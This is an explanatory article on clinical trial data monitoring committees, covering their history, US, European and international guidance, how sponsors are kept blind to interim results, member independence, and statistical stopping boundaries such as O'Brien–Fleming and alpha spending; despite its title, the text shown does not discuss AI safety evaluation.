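# Data monitoring committees in clinical trials as a safeguard against sponsor bias, and whether the model suits AI safety evaluation

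## What is a data monitoring committee, and why do trials have one?

A data monitoring committee is a small panel of outside experts who review a clinical trial's results while it is still running and advise the people in charge to continue, change or stop it. Some trials call the panel a data and safety monitoring board (DSMB) or an independent data monitoring committee (IDMC). Most members are physicians who know the disease, at least one is a biostatistician, and a panel of three can be enough, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advised in its *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006). In most trials, the committee is the only oversight group that can compare patients on the new treatment with patients not getting it before the trial ends, and the company that makes the treatment normally cannot make that comparison.

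### The parts of a trial

In a hypothetical trial, a drug company tests whether a tablet prevents second heart attacks in 8,000 heart patients at fifty hospitals. A computer randomly assigns each patient to take either the tablet or a placebo, a dummy pill that looks the same. The patients who take the placebo are the control group. Random assignment should make the two groups similar in age, smoking, severity of disease and everything else, apart from chance differences, so a clear difference in heart attacks at the end suggests that the tablet caused it. Neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking which pill. This is called blinding, and it keeps patients' hopes and doctors' expectations from influencing the results.

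The company is the trial's sponsor, which means it starts the trial, takes legal responsibility for it and pays for it. Public bodies can also be sponsors. The doctors who enroll and treat the patients are the investigators. A steering committee, made up of investigators, other experts and usually some of the sponsor's staff, manages recruitment, dropouts and the general running of the trial. An ethics board, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, weighs the risks to patients before the trial starts and keeps reviewing the trial at the hospitals it oversees. After the trial, a regulator, the FDA in the United States or the European Medicines Agency (EMA) in the European Union, judges whether the evidence is good enough for the tablet to be sold.

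Several of these people have a duty to protect the patients, but blinding makes it hard for them to tell what the tablet is doing. Even the ethics board generally sees only blinded data, according to the FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft replacement for its 2006 guidance.

### Why the people running a trial should not watch its results

Suppose that two years in, 400 of the 8,000 patients have died. That may be no more than expected among heart patients, and each hospital has seen only about eight of the deaths. But if 240 of the dead were taking the tablet and 160 the placebo, the tablet is very probably killing people, and no doctor at any one hospital could tell. Some harms are unusual enough that a single case can reveal them. The FDA's examples include agranulocytosis, a collapse in the number of certain white blood cells. But some heart attacks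 and deaths would happen in a trial of heart patients anyway, so to find an excess, somebody has to open the treatment codes and count the cases in each group.

The split could also favor the treatment, and then every further month leaves the control group without a treatment that works. In *Monitoring Committees*, the opening chapter of a casebook on trial monitoring, DeMets, Furberg and Friedman treat watching for both possibilities as a moral obligation for everyone involved in a trial. Investigators cannot wait until the end of the trial to find out that the treatment was harmful.

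Seeing a trial's interim results can change how people run it. An investigator who knows that the tablet is ahead may recruit different patients or follow enrolled patients differently, so the FDA recommends that a trial's investigators not sit on its committee. Trials with committees often last for years, and in that time new trial results, new tests and changes in standard care may give a sponsor good reasons to alter the plan. Suppose the company in the example wants to change the main outcome from deaths alone to deaths and heart attacks combined. The change can be a fair response to outside news if the company has not seen the results by group. But if it knows that the tablet is doing badly on deaths and well on heart attacks, nobody can trust the change, and the company itself may not be able to tell how much that knowledge influenced it. The FDA calls the result "unavoidable, but unmeasurable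 bias". Not knowing the results by group therefore helps even an honest sponsor, because it stays free to amend its own trial.

Some sponsors' interests are less innocent. A company may want a trial that is going badly to continue, since this keeps the product in development and the results might improve. It may want to stop a trial that is going well, to reach the market sooner and save the cost of the remaining patients, although an early lead is often partly luck. The FDA says that new financial considerations, production problems and difficulties with enrollment can also prompt changes to a trial. It acknowledges that sponsors often want interim results (the results from patients treated so far) to plan further trials or decide on production facilities. It calls this interest understandable but generally advises sponsors against acting on it. The agency adds that government sponsors can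 have different kinds of conflicts, but it thinks the same advantages and drawbacks are worth weighing whoever pays for the trial.

The committee addresses this problem by having outsiders review the trial data and share only their advice with the people running the trial. The separation is imperfect because the sponsor generally picks the members, sets their task and pays them, and also makes the final decision on whether to stop the trial. The FDA describes independence as a matter of degree and says that committees are "rarely, if ever, entirely independent" of the sponsor.

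### The Coronary Drug Project and the Greenberg Report

The Coronary Drug Project, a real trial much like the invented one, helped set the pattern. It began enrolling patients in 1965 under what was then the National Heart Institute, part of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). It compared five drugs that alter blood fats against placebo in 8,341 people who had already had a heart attack, at 53 clinical sites. DeMets and colleagues describe how its committees came about. From the outset, the trial had a Policy Board of nationally respected scientists who took no part in the trial and advised the Institute. But nobody was sure how best to organize such a large trial, and in 1967 the Institute commissioned a report on the question from a group led by Bernard Greenberg.

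The Greenberg Report described a board of senior scientists who contributed no data to the study as "almost essential". Greenberg's group also wanted a mechanism for ending a trial early, which might be needed if the accumulated data had answered the question sooner than expected, the trial clearly could not achieve its aims, or scientific advances elsewhere had made it unnecessary. The Institute was to end a trial only on the advice of consultants.

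Until 1968 the Coronary Drug Project's investigators received the accumulating outcome data. In April of that year the Policy Board recommended that they stop receiving it and that a new Safety Monitoring Committee review it regularly instead. The committee reported its concerns to the Policy Board, which advised the Institute. By present standards the committee had little independence. Its first members were Institute staff, staff of the data coordinating center, the chairman of the steering committee, the director of the laboratory that read the electrocardiograms, and one statistician from outside the study. Other outside members joined later.

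The short history in the FDA's 2024 draft traces the idea of a formal committee to the 1967 recommendations, along with the principle that people close to a trial should not see unblinded data. The passages that DeMets and colleagues reproduce from the report include the idea of a committee. They also include part of the reasoning for restricting access to data, in a call for senior scientists who contribute no data to the study. According to DeMets and colleagues, the Policy Board cut off the investigators' access to unblinded data a year later.

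Nearly all later cooperative trials that the Heart Institute funded had a separate committee to review outcomes, and other NIH institutes developed their own monitoring systems. Committees became common in company trials only from the 1990s. The FDA attributes this to more company trials with death or serious illness as the outcome, more joint trials with government agencies that insisted on committees, concern among scientists that stopping a trial early for benefit could bias its results, and pressure from ethics boards.

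### When a trial must have a committee, and when regulators only expect one

US law requires a data monitoring committee in one situation, emergency research in which some patients cannot consent, for instance because they arrive unconscious. An ethics board may approve such research only if, among other conditions, the sponsor sets up an independent committee (21 CFR 50.24) to monitor risks that these patients had no chance to weigh for themselves. FDA regulations otherwise leave the choice to the sponsor, though NIH and the Department of Veterans Affairs have required committees in some of the trials they fund.

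The rest is nonbinding guidance, in which the FDA uses "should" to make recommendations. In the 2006 text, the FDA recommends a committee for controlled trials of any size that compare rates of death or major illness. It also suggests one when an interim result might make it unethical to continue, when the treatment is invasive or possibly toxic, when the patients are vulnerable, such as children, pregnant women or the very old, or when the trial is large, long and spread over many hospitals. It does not recommend one for most studies. Committees cost money and complicate the work, and a short trial of a painkiller may be over before the members could usefully meet. If a short trial carries a serious risk, the sponsor can build in pauses so that a committee can review one batch of patients before the next enrolls.

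The European text, EMA's *Guideline on Data Monitoring Committees* (2005), is about as old. It took effect in January 2006, and EMA still listed it as current in June 2026. EMA later added *Questions and answers on Data Monitoring Committees issues* (2020), which clarifies when a committee is necessary at different stages of drug development and who is responsible for carrying out its decisions. Teerenstra (2025), a statistician with the Dutch medicines regulator, reported that a European working group on good clinical practice was planning to rewrite the guideline, subject to the agreement of EMA's committee on human medicines.

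The international standard for running trials sits above both. Regulators and industry write it together in the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which finalised its *Guideline for Good Clinical Practice E6(R3)* (2025) in January 2025 and adopted an updated version on 16 June 2026. Under its permissive definition, reproduced in *Independent Data Monitoring Committee (IDMC)* by ACRP, a trade association for trial professionals, a committee "may be established by the sponsor" to assess progress, safety data and critical efficacy outcomes at intervals and to recommend continuing, modifying or stopping the trial. In the European Union, the principles and first annex of E6(R3) have applied since 23 July 2025, according to *ICH E6(R3) Good Clinical Practice* on The Front Room, a site that reposts regulatory notices. The second annex applies from 15 January 2027, according to EMA's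 *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026).

NIH is also revising its 1998 monitoring policy, which covers clinical trials. On 2 November 2026 it released a draft that would extend the policy to all the clinical research it supports, almost two-thirds of which is not trials, according to CITI Program's *Draft Update to Data and Safety Monitoring Policy*. Before work with participants begins, each study would need an NIH-approved monitoring plan proportionate to its risks, but the plan would not have to include a committee. Comments are due by 6 January 2027.

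### The FDA's 2024 draft and the objections to it

The FDA published its draft replacement for the 2006 guidance in February 2024. The agency still labeled the draft as neither final nor in effect in July 2026, and still listed the 2006 guidance as final in September 2026. Sponsors therefore work under the 2006 guidance while reading the draft for signs of what the FDA will expect.

The biggest change is that the FDA is more open to committees. In 2006 it told sponsors to limit them to cases of particular need. In the draft it describes committees in rare-disease, modest-sized and early-phase trials, and some that oversee a company's whole program for a drug. It strongly recommends one wherever patients risk serious illness or death, and sees value in one where doctors have little experience with the field. Tobolowsky, Li and Clissold (2024), in *How to Run DMC?*, a comparison of the two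 texts on a law firm's blog, point out that the draft drops the old language against committees in early-phase studies and the warning that stopping a trial of a less serious condition early for effectiveness is "rarely appropriate".

The draft guidance would also involve the FDA more. Under the 2006 text, the agency would ask to communicate directly with a committee only in rare and urgent cases, and the draft drops that restriction. It suggests that a committee's charter, the document that fixes its procedures, include a way to inform the FDA when members leave or the sponsor disbands the committee.

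The draft also describes two other bodies. One is an adaptation committee, for trials whose plans allow changes based on interim results (a separate ICH guideline, E20, covers these adaptive trials). The other is a team that reviews safety data across several trials to decide whether the sponsor must report a suspected side effect to the FDA. The threshold for reporting can be lower than the threshold for stopping a trial, so a sponsor might report a serious risk while the data monitoring committee, which also sees the benefits, advises continuing. Tobolowsky and colleagues see this as an advantage for the sponsor, since a trial that would otherwise have ended might continue.

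The FDA's draft guidance, read literally, contradicts itself on whether a committee should see efficacy data. The FDA says in one passage that either a committee or a safety team may review unblinded side-effect data, but that whoever does so should stay blind to efficacy data. In another, it insists that a committee needs the efficacy results, because it cannot judge a harm without knowing the benefit. The second passage fits the purpose of a committee far better. *Industry advises practical fixes for new FDA guidance on data monitoring committees* (Hayes, 2024) reports that AdvaMed, which represents device makers, objected to the restriction, and that the drug company Regeneron asked for clearer wording.

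In comments on the FDA's draft guidance, PhRMA, the American drug industry's trade association, argued that early trials are often exploratory and that the sponsor's own team needs the data throughout, so these trials may not need the independent statisticians whom the FDA wants between sponsor and committee. That is a fair description of early research, but it also means that a committee in such a trial cannot keep the sponsor blind to the data. PhRMA and the South Korean company Samsung Bioepis both asked for more flexible conflict-of-interest rules because, they said, too few qualified people exist, especially in rare diseases. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation asked the FDA to restore a passage from the 2006 guidance, missing from the draft, that raised the possibility of including a committee member who has the disease or is a close relative of someone who does.

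According to Hayes, the comment period closed on 13 April 2024. The 2006 guidance began as a draft in November 2001 and took more than four years to become final.

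## Who may see the results while a trial is running?

Normally only the committee's members and the statisticians who prepare its reports see a trial's results by treatment group before the trial ends. Fleming (2025), a biostatistician, would give others access only on a "need-to-know" basis. But the committee also has to question the sponsor, hear its news and advise it, so committees follow a routine that lets them do this without revealing the results. The hypothetical heart trial illustrates this routine.

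### One review, step by step

The sponsor and the committee start by agreeing on a charter, which either side can draft. It lists the questions the committee will address and the recommendations it can make. It also sets practical rules, such as when the committee meets, how many members must attend, who may attend each part of a meeting, and who writes and stores the reports. In its 2024 draft, the FDA recommends that every member agree to the charter before the first interim analysis, and ideally before the first patient enrolls. If the committee settled its procedures later, critics could suspect that it had fitted them to the results.

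The FDA notes that charters have become longer and more detailed. The Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI, 2025), a US partnership that works on better ways to run trials, asks for a short, plain-language charter that "empowers rather than handicaps" the committee. CTTI also wants members to review the trial's plan together before recruitment starts, when they have the best chance to suggest changes to the design. Once they have seen unblinded data, they should not redesign the trial, although they can still recommend changes that protect patients.

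Some months into the trial, the staff who manage the database take a data cut, a copy of the records as of a chosen day. The copy does not show who received the tablet. It may include unsettled cases, such as a patient whose chest pain may or may not have been a heart attack. A separate panel of doctors, who do not know which treatment each patient received, decides these cases. The committee should never decide them, because its members know which group is ahead. CTTI does allow the committee to see data that nobody has yet checked or ruled on, since fully checked data may be months old.

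The copy goes to the independent statistical group. Its statisticians match the records to the list of treatment codes and can then see how the tablet is doing. The FDA generally discourages sponsors from giving this job to their own employees.

The statisticians then write two reports. The open report covers recruitment, dropouts, late paperwork and similar matters for all patients pooled, and the sponsor receives it. The closed report compares deaths, heart attacks and side effects between the groups, and only the committee receives it.

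Pooled figures can also hint at whether a treatment works. Suppose the company expected 5% of the 4,000 placebo patients to die within two years and hoped the tablet would prevent a quarter of deaths. It would expect 200 deaths on placebo and 150 on the tablet, or 350 in all. If it learned that 400 patients had died, it might conclude that the tablet does nothing. But the tablet could still be preventing a quarter of deaths if the patients were sicker than expected, with 229 deaths on placebo and 171 on the tablet. In its 2006 guidance, the FDA therefore advises sponsors to limit even pooled outcome data to people who need it to do their jobs.

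The meeting also has an open and a closed session. In the open session, the sponsor and the lead investigators discuss the open report with the committee, answer questions and share outside news, such as the results of a similar trial. CTTI recommends admitting only the sponsor's trial leaders, keeping the session short and meeting at a neutral location, not at the sponsor's offices or anywhere especially luxurious. The visitors leave before the closed session, in which the members discuss the closed report with the statistician who prepared it. That statistician has no vote, but the committee has its own statistician who does. The FDA advised in 2006 that if a sponsor insists on sending someone to the closed session, the members should be able to continue in an executive session, with nobody else in the room.

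Committee members can ask for extra analyses or an unscheduled meeting, and CTTI says they need not notify the sponsor. This protects the committee's freedom and also helps keep the interim results secret, because a sponsor that heard of a sudden request for more data on strokes would guess why.

The committee sends its recommendation to the steering committee or to senior people at the sponsor, not to the staff who run the trial daily. If the committee wants no changes, the FDA suggests a report as simple as "The DMC recommends that the trial continue as designed." If the committee wants a change, it gives its reasons and the minimum data the sponsor needs to decide. It also keeps separate minutes of the closed session, and these normally stay confidential until the trial ends.

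| Step | Sponsor and steering committee | Independent statistical group | Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter signed | The rules | The rules | The rules |
| Data cut taken | Records without treatment codes | The same records | Nothing new |
| Codes joined to data | Nothing new | Results by group | Nothing new |
| Open report and session | Pooled data on the trial's conduct | Results by group | Pooled data on the trial's conduct |
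| Closed report and session | Nothing new | Results by group | Results by group |
| Recommendation | The advice, without results | Results by group | Results by group |

### What counts as independent

Under the FDA's 2024 draft, independent members have no part in designing or running the trial, or in deciding which events count as outcomes, except through their committee work. Apart from their pay for serving, they have no significant financial or other important connection to the sponsor or the trial's other organizers. They also have no other professional or financial relationship that could influence their judgment of the data, or that others could perceive as influencing it. Perception matters because outsiders cannot watch the closed session and must judge the committee's independence mostly by who its members are.

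Someone can meet one part of this definition and fail another. A heart specialist who advises the tablet's maker for a fee lacks financial independence. Under the draft, so does a specialist with a continuing financial tie to a company selling a rival tablet, a case the 2006 guidance did not mention. A professor who has argued for years that such tablets are useless may have no money at stake, but she lacks intellectual independence. The FDA has become stricter about people like her, moving from saying in 2006 that they "may" not be the best choice to calling them "usually not appropriate" in the draft. A doctor who enrolls patients in the trial may own no shares and hold no strong views, but he is not independent of its conduct.

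The FDA warns against making the definition too strict, since the researchers who know a disease best have usually worked with the companies and investigators in the field. CTTI would allow a minor tie, such as serving on a committee for the same sponsor several years ago for a different product, if the member discloses it to the sponsor and the other members. Members would declare their ties again at every meeting, and a member with a serious new one might have to resign.

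### Other groups that watch over a trial

A DMC is not necessarily independent of the sponsor. EFPIA (2019), the European drug industry's federation, told EMA that people sometimes use the term for the job of monitoring, whether or not those doing it are independent. CTTI distinguishes external committees from internal ones, which are within the sponsor's organization.

An ethics board has more formal power than a data monitoring committee, because it can withdraw its approval while the committee only advises. But a trial can have many ethics boards, each blinded and responsible for its own hospitals, and just one committee, which sees the results by group for every hospital.

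A sponsor's internal safety committee may decide which side effects to report to the FDA, and it often examines them case by case. The data monitoring committee mostly compares rates between groups, and the FDA recommends that it not routinely review every case.

A dose-escalation committee, or safety review committee, works in the earliest trials, where doctors look for a dose that patients can tolerate. *Beyond the IDMC* (Kosov, Kloss and Bradley, 2026) describes its members as the sponsor's medical staff and the trial's own investigators. In the traditional design, three patients receive a dose, doctors watch for serious side effects for 21 to 28 days, and the committee decides whether the next patients should receive more. It reviews each patient's data individually, ideally within 72 hours of receiving it, and the trial team acts on its decision immediately. Kosov and colleagues, who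 work for a company that runs trials for sponsors, suggest adding one or two outsiders to make the committee more objective.

Nobody on such a committee is blinded. That does little harm if the trial only looks for a safe dose, and many early trials have no control group whose results anyone could hide. But Kosov and colleagues cite a count of 36 targeted cancer drugs that the FDA approved for 46 uses between 2012 and 2023 based on such early trials. One was avapritinib, for a rare stomach and bowel tumor, which the FDA approved in 2020 after a trial that included 43 patients with the relevant mutation. For these drugs, people who ran the trial that supported approval could also see all its results.

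### Why secrecy matters even when everyone is honest

Suppose a committee member reveals that the heart tablet looks good. This can harm the trial even if nobody cheats. Some doctors might stop enrolling their sickest patients to avoid the risk of giving them a placebo, so later patients would be healthier than earlier ones. A doctor who suspects that a patient is on placebo might prescribe an extra drug, which would narrow the gap between the groups. Another might unconsciously be quicker to diagnose odd chest pain as a heart attack if she thinks the patient is on placebo. A third might not report a patient's dizzy spell because he thinks the tablet works.

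*The Adaptive designs CONSORT Extension (ACE) statement*, a guideline for reporting adaptive trials, lists all but the first of these changes as ones to guard against. It warns that even speculation about the results can cause them. An early lead is often partly luck, so the doctors may also be reacting to one that would have disappeared anyway.

A company that knows how its trial is going has information that could move its share price. The FDA lists protection from the securities problems this can cause as one advantage of keeping a commercial sponsor blinded.

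Readers of a published trial often cannot tell how well it kept its interim results confidential. The ACE statement cites two reviews of adaptive trials, in which 52 of 68 trials and 151 of 251 trials, respectively, did not disclose any methods for limiting bias from access to those results. Some of these trials may have had safeguards but not described them.

Keeping interim results confidential still matters when doctors and patients know who is getting which treatment. In *GALA*, a trial that compared general with local anesthesia for surgery on an artery in the neck, the surgical teams knew which one each patient had. But the steering committee, except for the trial's statistician, was to stay blinded to the outcomes by group. A surgeon can learn little about the overall result from their own cases, so the comparison across all hospitals is the part worth hiding.

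Even a regulator can be denied interim results. *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial* describes how, during a large open trial of treatments for patients in hospital with COVID-19, the UK's drug regulator asked the committee several times to suspend recruitment or hand over unblinded data on deaths. The committee held to the principle that it should keep such analyses to itself. Its members feared that outsiders with part of the data might close a treatment group too early, and they thought regulators could judge the final results more objectively if they had not helped to monitor them. The FDA generally keeps its own staff blinded for a similar reason. But if a sponsor has seen interim data and uses it to justify a change to the trial, the agency will typically ask to see the data too.

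The rule has exceptions. According to *Survey of professional views on sharing interim results*, committees may share revealing results when they recommend stopping early, when they are worried about patients' safety, or when a regulator needs the data for an early approval. In a trial with a long follow-up, interim results might also help some patients and their doctors make an important treatment choice. If the results stay secret, those patients may have to decide without information that the committee already has.

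Other trials restrict access to interim results less strictly. *Adjunctive duration-doubled transcranial direct current stimulation for the treatment of depressive patients*, the protocol for a trial of mild electrical brain stimulation in patients with suicidal thoughts, provides for a committee independent of the sponsor and two interim analyses by an independent statistician. It also gives the research team access to the interim results. Patients still get an independent safety check, but giving the team this access removes most of the trial's protection against bias.

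### Should the committee know which group is which?

Some people would blind the committee as well, by labeling the results Group A and Group B without telling members which group is taking the tablet. The FDA's 2006 guidance sets out two arguments for this approach. Members who do not know which treatment is doing better cannot accidentally reveal it, and members who hope that the tablet works cannot interpret the results in its favor.

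The FDA recommends against hiding from the committee which group is receiving the drug, mainly because the committee has to weigh harms against benefits. If the drug is known to cause bleeding, members can guess that the group with more bleeding is taking it. To prevent this, the statisticians would have to use different codes for side effects and for benefits, so that Group A in one table was not Group A in the other. Members then couldn't tell whether the group that bled more also lived longer.

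The committee also needs to know which group is taking the tablet, because the right standard for stopping a trial depends on whether the tablet appears to help or harm. If 240 patients in Group A and 160 in Group B have died, and Group A is taking the tablet, the members may want to stop the trial at once. If Group A is taking the placebo, they may want stronger evidence first, because a false claim of benefit would put a useless drug into wide use.

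Coding the groups as A and B does not hide much, because the size of the gap between them is sensitive information. In its 2024 draft, the FDA treats any results split this way as unblinded, even if no one knows what the letters stand for.

As a common compromise, the printed reports identify the groups by letter and the statisticians send committee members the key separately. A lost report then reveals less, and the members still know which group is which. *Effect of early and intensive nutrition care*, the protocol for a trial of dietary support for people with cancer of the upper digestive tract, restricts access further. Only the committee's chair would receive the interim results and learn the groups' identities, and the chair would discuss them with the other members only if there was a case for stopping the trial. This would reduce the number of people who could leak the results, but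 it would leave one person to decide whether the others needed to know.

The FDA has the better argument. Coding protects against carelessness, and a separate key protects against it almost as well. The worry about biased members is more serious, but choosing independent members deals with it without making the committee's main task harder.

### What "continue as planned" tells outsiders

Most reviews end with a recommendation to continue, which the sponsor may announce. The wording doesn't disclose any results, but outsiders may know from the published plan that the committee would have considered stopping if the results had crossed a stopping boundary. They can then infer that the results probably did not cross one.

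Hearing that a trial will continue can make outsiders slightly more or slightly less confident in the treatment, depending on the trial's stopping rules. Suppose that half of all heart tablets work as hoped and half do nothing, and that a committee checks the results once, halfway through. In one common design, the committee stops the trial if the benefit is already overwhelming, which happens in about 31 of 100 trials of a tablet that works and almost never in trials of one that doesn't. An outsider who hears "continue" should then lower their estimate of the chance that the tablet works from 50% to about 41%, because a working tablet might have ended the trial early. If the committee also stops whenever patients on the tablet are doing no better than those on placebo, it ends about half of the trials of useless tablets, and hearing "continue" should instead raise the estimate to about 58%.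 Real committees treat their stopping boundaries as guidelines, so outsiders can infer even less from the announcement.

A single statistic can reveal how a trial is going. *Sharing interim trial results by the Data Safety Monitoring Board* describes a heart trial whose investigators had asked for more money. Before agreeing, the funder asked for the trial's conditional power, the chance, given the results so far, that it would end in a statistically significant result if the treatment worked as well as the protocol assumed. The committee refused because it thought the figure would unmask the interim results.

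A simple calculation supports the committee. Statisticians can measure a trial's progress on a scale where it needs a final score of 1.96 to succeed. A trial designed to have a 90% chance of success is expected to reach 3.24, with 1.62 from each half. Suppose the committee reports halfway through that the conditional power is 50%. The score so far plus the 1.62 still expected must then equal 1.96, so the first half contributed only 0.34. Anyone who knows the trial's design can work out that the benefit so far is about a fifth of what the investigators hoped for.

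## How does a committee decide that a trial should stop?

A committee may recommend ending a trial early because the treatment clearly works, because it is harming patients, or because the trial is very unlikely to show a benefit, which statisticians call futility. Members use their judgment, but they also agree in advance on stopping boundaries, which are numerical thresholds that the results must cross before they consider stopping. Without boundaries, a committee that checks the results several times will too often mistake a chance result for a benefit.

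### Why repeated looks mislead

Suppose the heart tablet does nothing. The two groups are the same size, so each death is as likely to occur in one as in the other, like a coin toss. The typical gap between the groups is about the square root of the total number of deaths, so after 100 deaths a gap of 10 is unremarkable. Statisticians divide the gap by that square root to get a z-score:

z ≈ (deaths on placebo − deaths on tablet) ÷ √(total deaths)

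A trial that tests its results once, at the end, conventionally counts a z-score above 1.96 or below −1.96 as statistically significant. If the tablet does nothing, luck alone produces a significant result in 5% of trials. This 5% is the false positive rate. Half of these false positives are apparent benefits and half are apparent harms.

Each extra test of a trial's data raises the chance that a useless treatment will appear to have an effect. According to SISCER's *Interim Monitoring*, a set of University of Washington course slides, testing at the 5% level at five equally spaced looks raises the false positive rate to 14.2%. Two looks give 8.3%, ten give 19.3% and twenty give 24.8%. With unlimited looks, a useless treatment is certain to appear effective or harmful at some point. Five looks give a lower rate than five tests on entirely separate patients, which would give 22.6%, because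 each look includes the patients from the earlier ones and so the results tend to agree. DeMets, Pocock and Julian (1999), in a review of trials in which the new treatment seemed to do harm, put the rate for five looks at nearly 19%, but that is the figure for ten.

Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, simulated a trial of a treatment with no effect. When the trial was about 40% complete, with 143 patients in each group, 45 patients had done well in one group and 29 in the other, a statistically significant gap of 16. The gap was also 16 at the end of the trial, but it was no longer significant because the groups were much larger. A team that stopped at the first significant result would have announced a benefit that did not exist. Ellenberg (2012), in *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity*, recalls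 that investigators in the early days of clinical trials often reviewed the results themselves and stopped as soon as the results became significant.

### Three ways to set a boundary

Statisticians responded by demanding stronger evidence at interim looks, but disagreed about how much stricter to be at each one. Suppose the heart trial runs until about 565 patients have died, which gives it roughly a 90% chance of detecting a one-quarter reduction in deaths. The committee looks at the results after every 113 deaths. The table shows the z-score needed to stop for benefit at each look under different rules, with the corresponding difference in deaths between groups in parentheses.

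| Look | Total deaths | No adjustment | Haybittle–Peto | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 113 | 1.96 (21) | 3.00 (32) | 2.41 (26) | 4.56 (49) |
| 2 | 226 | 1.96 (30) | 3.00 (46) | 2.41 (37) | 3.23 (49) |
| 3 | 339 | 1.96 (37) | 3.00 (56) | 2.41 (45) | 2.63 (49) |
| 4 | 452 | 1.96 (42) | 3.00 (64) | 2.41 (52) | 2.28 (49) |
| 5 | 565 | 1.96 (47) | 1.96 (47) | 2.41 (58) | 2.04 (49) |

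The Haybittle–Peto boundary, from 1971, is the simplest stopping rule. The committee needs a z-score of at least 3 to stop the trial early at any interim look, and the final analysis uses the ordinary threshold of 1.96. Interim scores of 3 are so rare by chance that the overall false positive rate stays close to 5%. A later version keeps the rate within 5% by making the final test slightly stricter.

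Pocock's boundary, from 1977, uses the same threshold c at every look. Statisticians choose c so that a useless treatment has a 5% chance of crossing it, in either direction, at least once during the planned looks. For five looks, c is 2.413.

O'Brien and Fleming's boundary, from 1979, starts very high and falls. At look k, the threshold is:

z = a ÷ √k

For five looks, a is 4.562. The total number of deaths grows in proportion to k, so the falling threshold corresponds to the same gap in deaths at every look. In the heart trial, the committee would consider stopping at any look where the tablet group had at least 49 fewer deaths than the placebo group.

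Suppose that at the third look 150 patients on the tablet and 190 on placebo have died. The z-score is 40 ÷ √340, or 2.17. A committee with no boundary would stop the trial because 2.17 is above 1.96, but a committee using any of the three boundaries would continue. At the fourth look the deaths are 200 and 250, so the z-score is 50 ÷ √450, or 2.36. This crosses the O'Brien–Fleming boundary of 2.28 but not Pocock's 2.41 or Haybittle–Peto's 3.

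Pocock's rule makes early stopping easier but the final test stricter. Suppose the committee in the example continues the trial and the gap is still 50 after 565 deaths. The z-score is then 2.10, which would pass under the other two rules but fail under Pocock's. A trial using Pocock's rule therefore needs more patients. In an example from SISCER, a trial with no interim looks needs 165 patients per group. With four looks, counting the final one, it needs 168 under an O'Brien–Fleming rule and 195 under Pocock's. Pocock later recommended against his own procedure.

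The Haybittle–Peto rule has a different weakness. A trial can succeed on weaker evidence than the committee earlier found insufficient. Suppose the gap is 62 at the fourth look, a z-score of 2.92, and the committee continues because the rule requires 3. If the tablet then does badly over the last 113 deaths and the gap shrinks to 47, the final z-score is 1.98 and the trial succeeds. Among boundaries that avoid this contradiction, O'Brien and Fleming's falls the fastest. It also requires overwhelming evidence early, when few patients have had the outcome and staff may still be learning the protocol. These are good reasons to prefer it for most large trials.

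### Spending the false positive rate

Pocock's and O'Brien and Fleming's boundaries assume a fixed number of equally spaced looks, but committees meet when their members are available, and deaths do not occur at regular intervals. Haybittle and Peto's boundary tolerates uneven timing but still needs a planned number of looks to control the error rate exactly.

In 1983 Lan and DeMets proposed treating the false positive rate as a budget. Statisticians decide in advance how much of it the trial may have spent by any given point, and work out each threshold when the look takes place. They measure progress by the information fraction, t, which in a trial that counts deaths is the number so far divided by the number planned. The most popular spending rule produces boundaries much like O'Brien and Fleming's. For a trial that allows a 2.5% chance of a false benefit, the amount spent by point t is:

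α(t) = 2 × [1 − Φ(2.2414 ÷ √t)]

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a z-score produced by chance alone falls below x. At the end of the trial, when t is 1, the formula gives 2.5%. Halfway through, it gives 0.15%, whereas a Pocock-like spending rule would already have used about 1.55%.

SISCER works through a trial planned to end after 200 deaths:

- The committee first meets after 58 deaths, so t is 0.29. The formula allows it to have spent 0.003%. A useless treatment has that chance of reaching a z-score of 4.00, so 4.00 is the threshold.
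- The second meeting follows 110 deaths, when t is 0.55, and the total allowance has risen to 0.25%. The threshold falls to 2.81. Finding it takes software, because the calculation must allow for trials that would already have stopped at the first look.
- At the end, the remaining allowance gives a threshold of 1.97, barely above the usual 1.96.

The method would still have kept the false positive rate at its limit if the committee had met at other times or more often, as long as members did not choose the dates based on the results. A committee that sees a promising trend and schedules another test for benefit a month later adds a chance of a false positive that the calculation does not cover.

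### When a trial is unlikely to succeed

Committees often judge futility using conditional power, the trial's chance of eventual success. The heart committee in the previous section refused to give its funder this figure. It depends on what statisticians assume about the patients still to come.

The calculation treats the final z-score as a sum of two parts. The part already earned is z√t, and the rest depends on the remaining patients. If θ is the final z-score that the trial would be expected to reach under the chosen assumption, then:

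Conditional power = Φ[(z√t + θ(1 − t) − 1.96) ÷ √(1 − t)]

Suppose that at the third look, with 60% of the information collected, 165 patients on the tablet and 174 on placebo have died. The z-score is about 0.5, so the trial has accumulated 0.5 × √0.6, or 0.39, of the 1.96 needed for a significant result.

If the current trend continues, the remaining 40% of the trial should add about 0.26, for a total of 0.65. That is 1.31 short. Chance typically moves the score by √0.4, or 0.63, over the remaining part, so the tablet would need a favorable movement about twice that size. The conditional power is about 2%.

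If the tablet instead works as well as the planners hoped from now on, the rest of the trial should add much more to the score. A trial planned for 90% power has an expected final score of 3.24, and the remaining 40% of the trial should contribute 40% of that, or 1.30. The expected total would be 1.68, only 0.28 short of the required 1.96, and the conditional power is about 33%.

Committees commonly consider stopping when conditional power is below 10 to 20%, so in this trial the decision depends on the treatment effect assumed for the remainder. SISCER treats the planned effect as the main assumption and suggests that committees also look at others. The current trend is unstable early in a trial, but the planned effect can be too optimistic later. In this example, assuming the planned effect means assuming that the tablet will do far better in the last 40% of the trial than it did in the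 first 60%.

Committees also weigh evidence that a conditional power calculation leaves out. The Cardiovascular Inflammation Reduction Trial tested whether low-dose methotrexate prevents heart attacks, strokes and deaths. Its conditional power, the chance of a statistically significant result if the drug had the planned effect, was still 28%, but the committee recommended stopping in March 2018, after the trial had enrolled 4,786 of a planned 7,000 patients. The results had crossed a boundary for lack of benefit, the drug had not lowered a blood marker of inflammation as hoped, and other trials of similar drugs had found much smaller benefits than this one was designed to detect.

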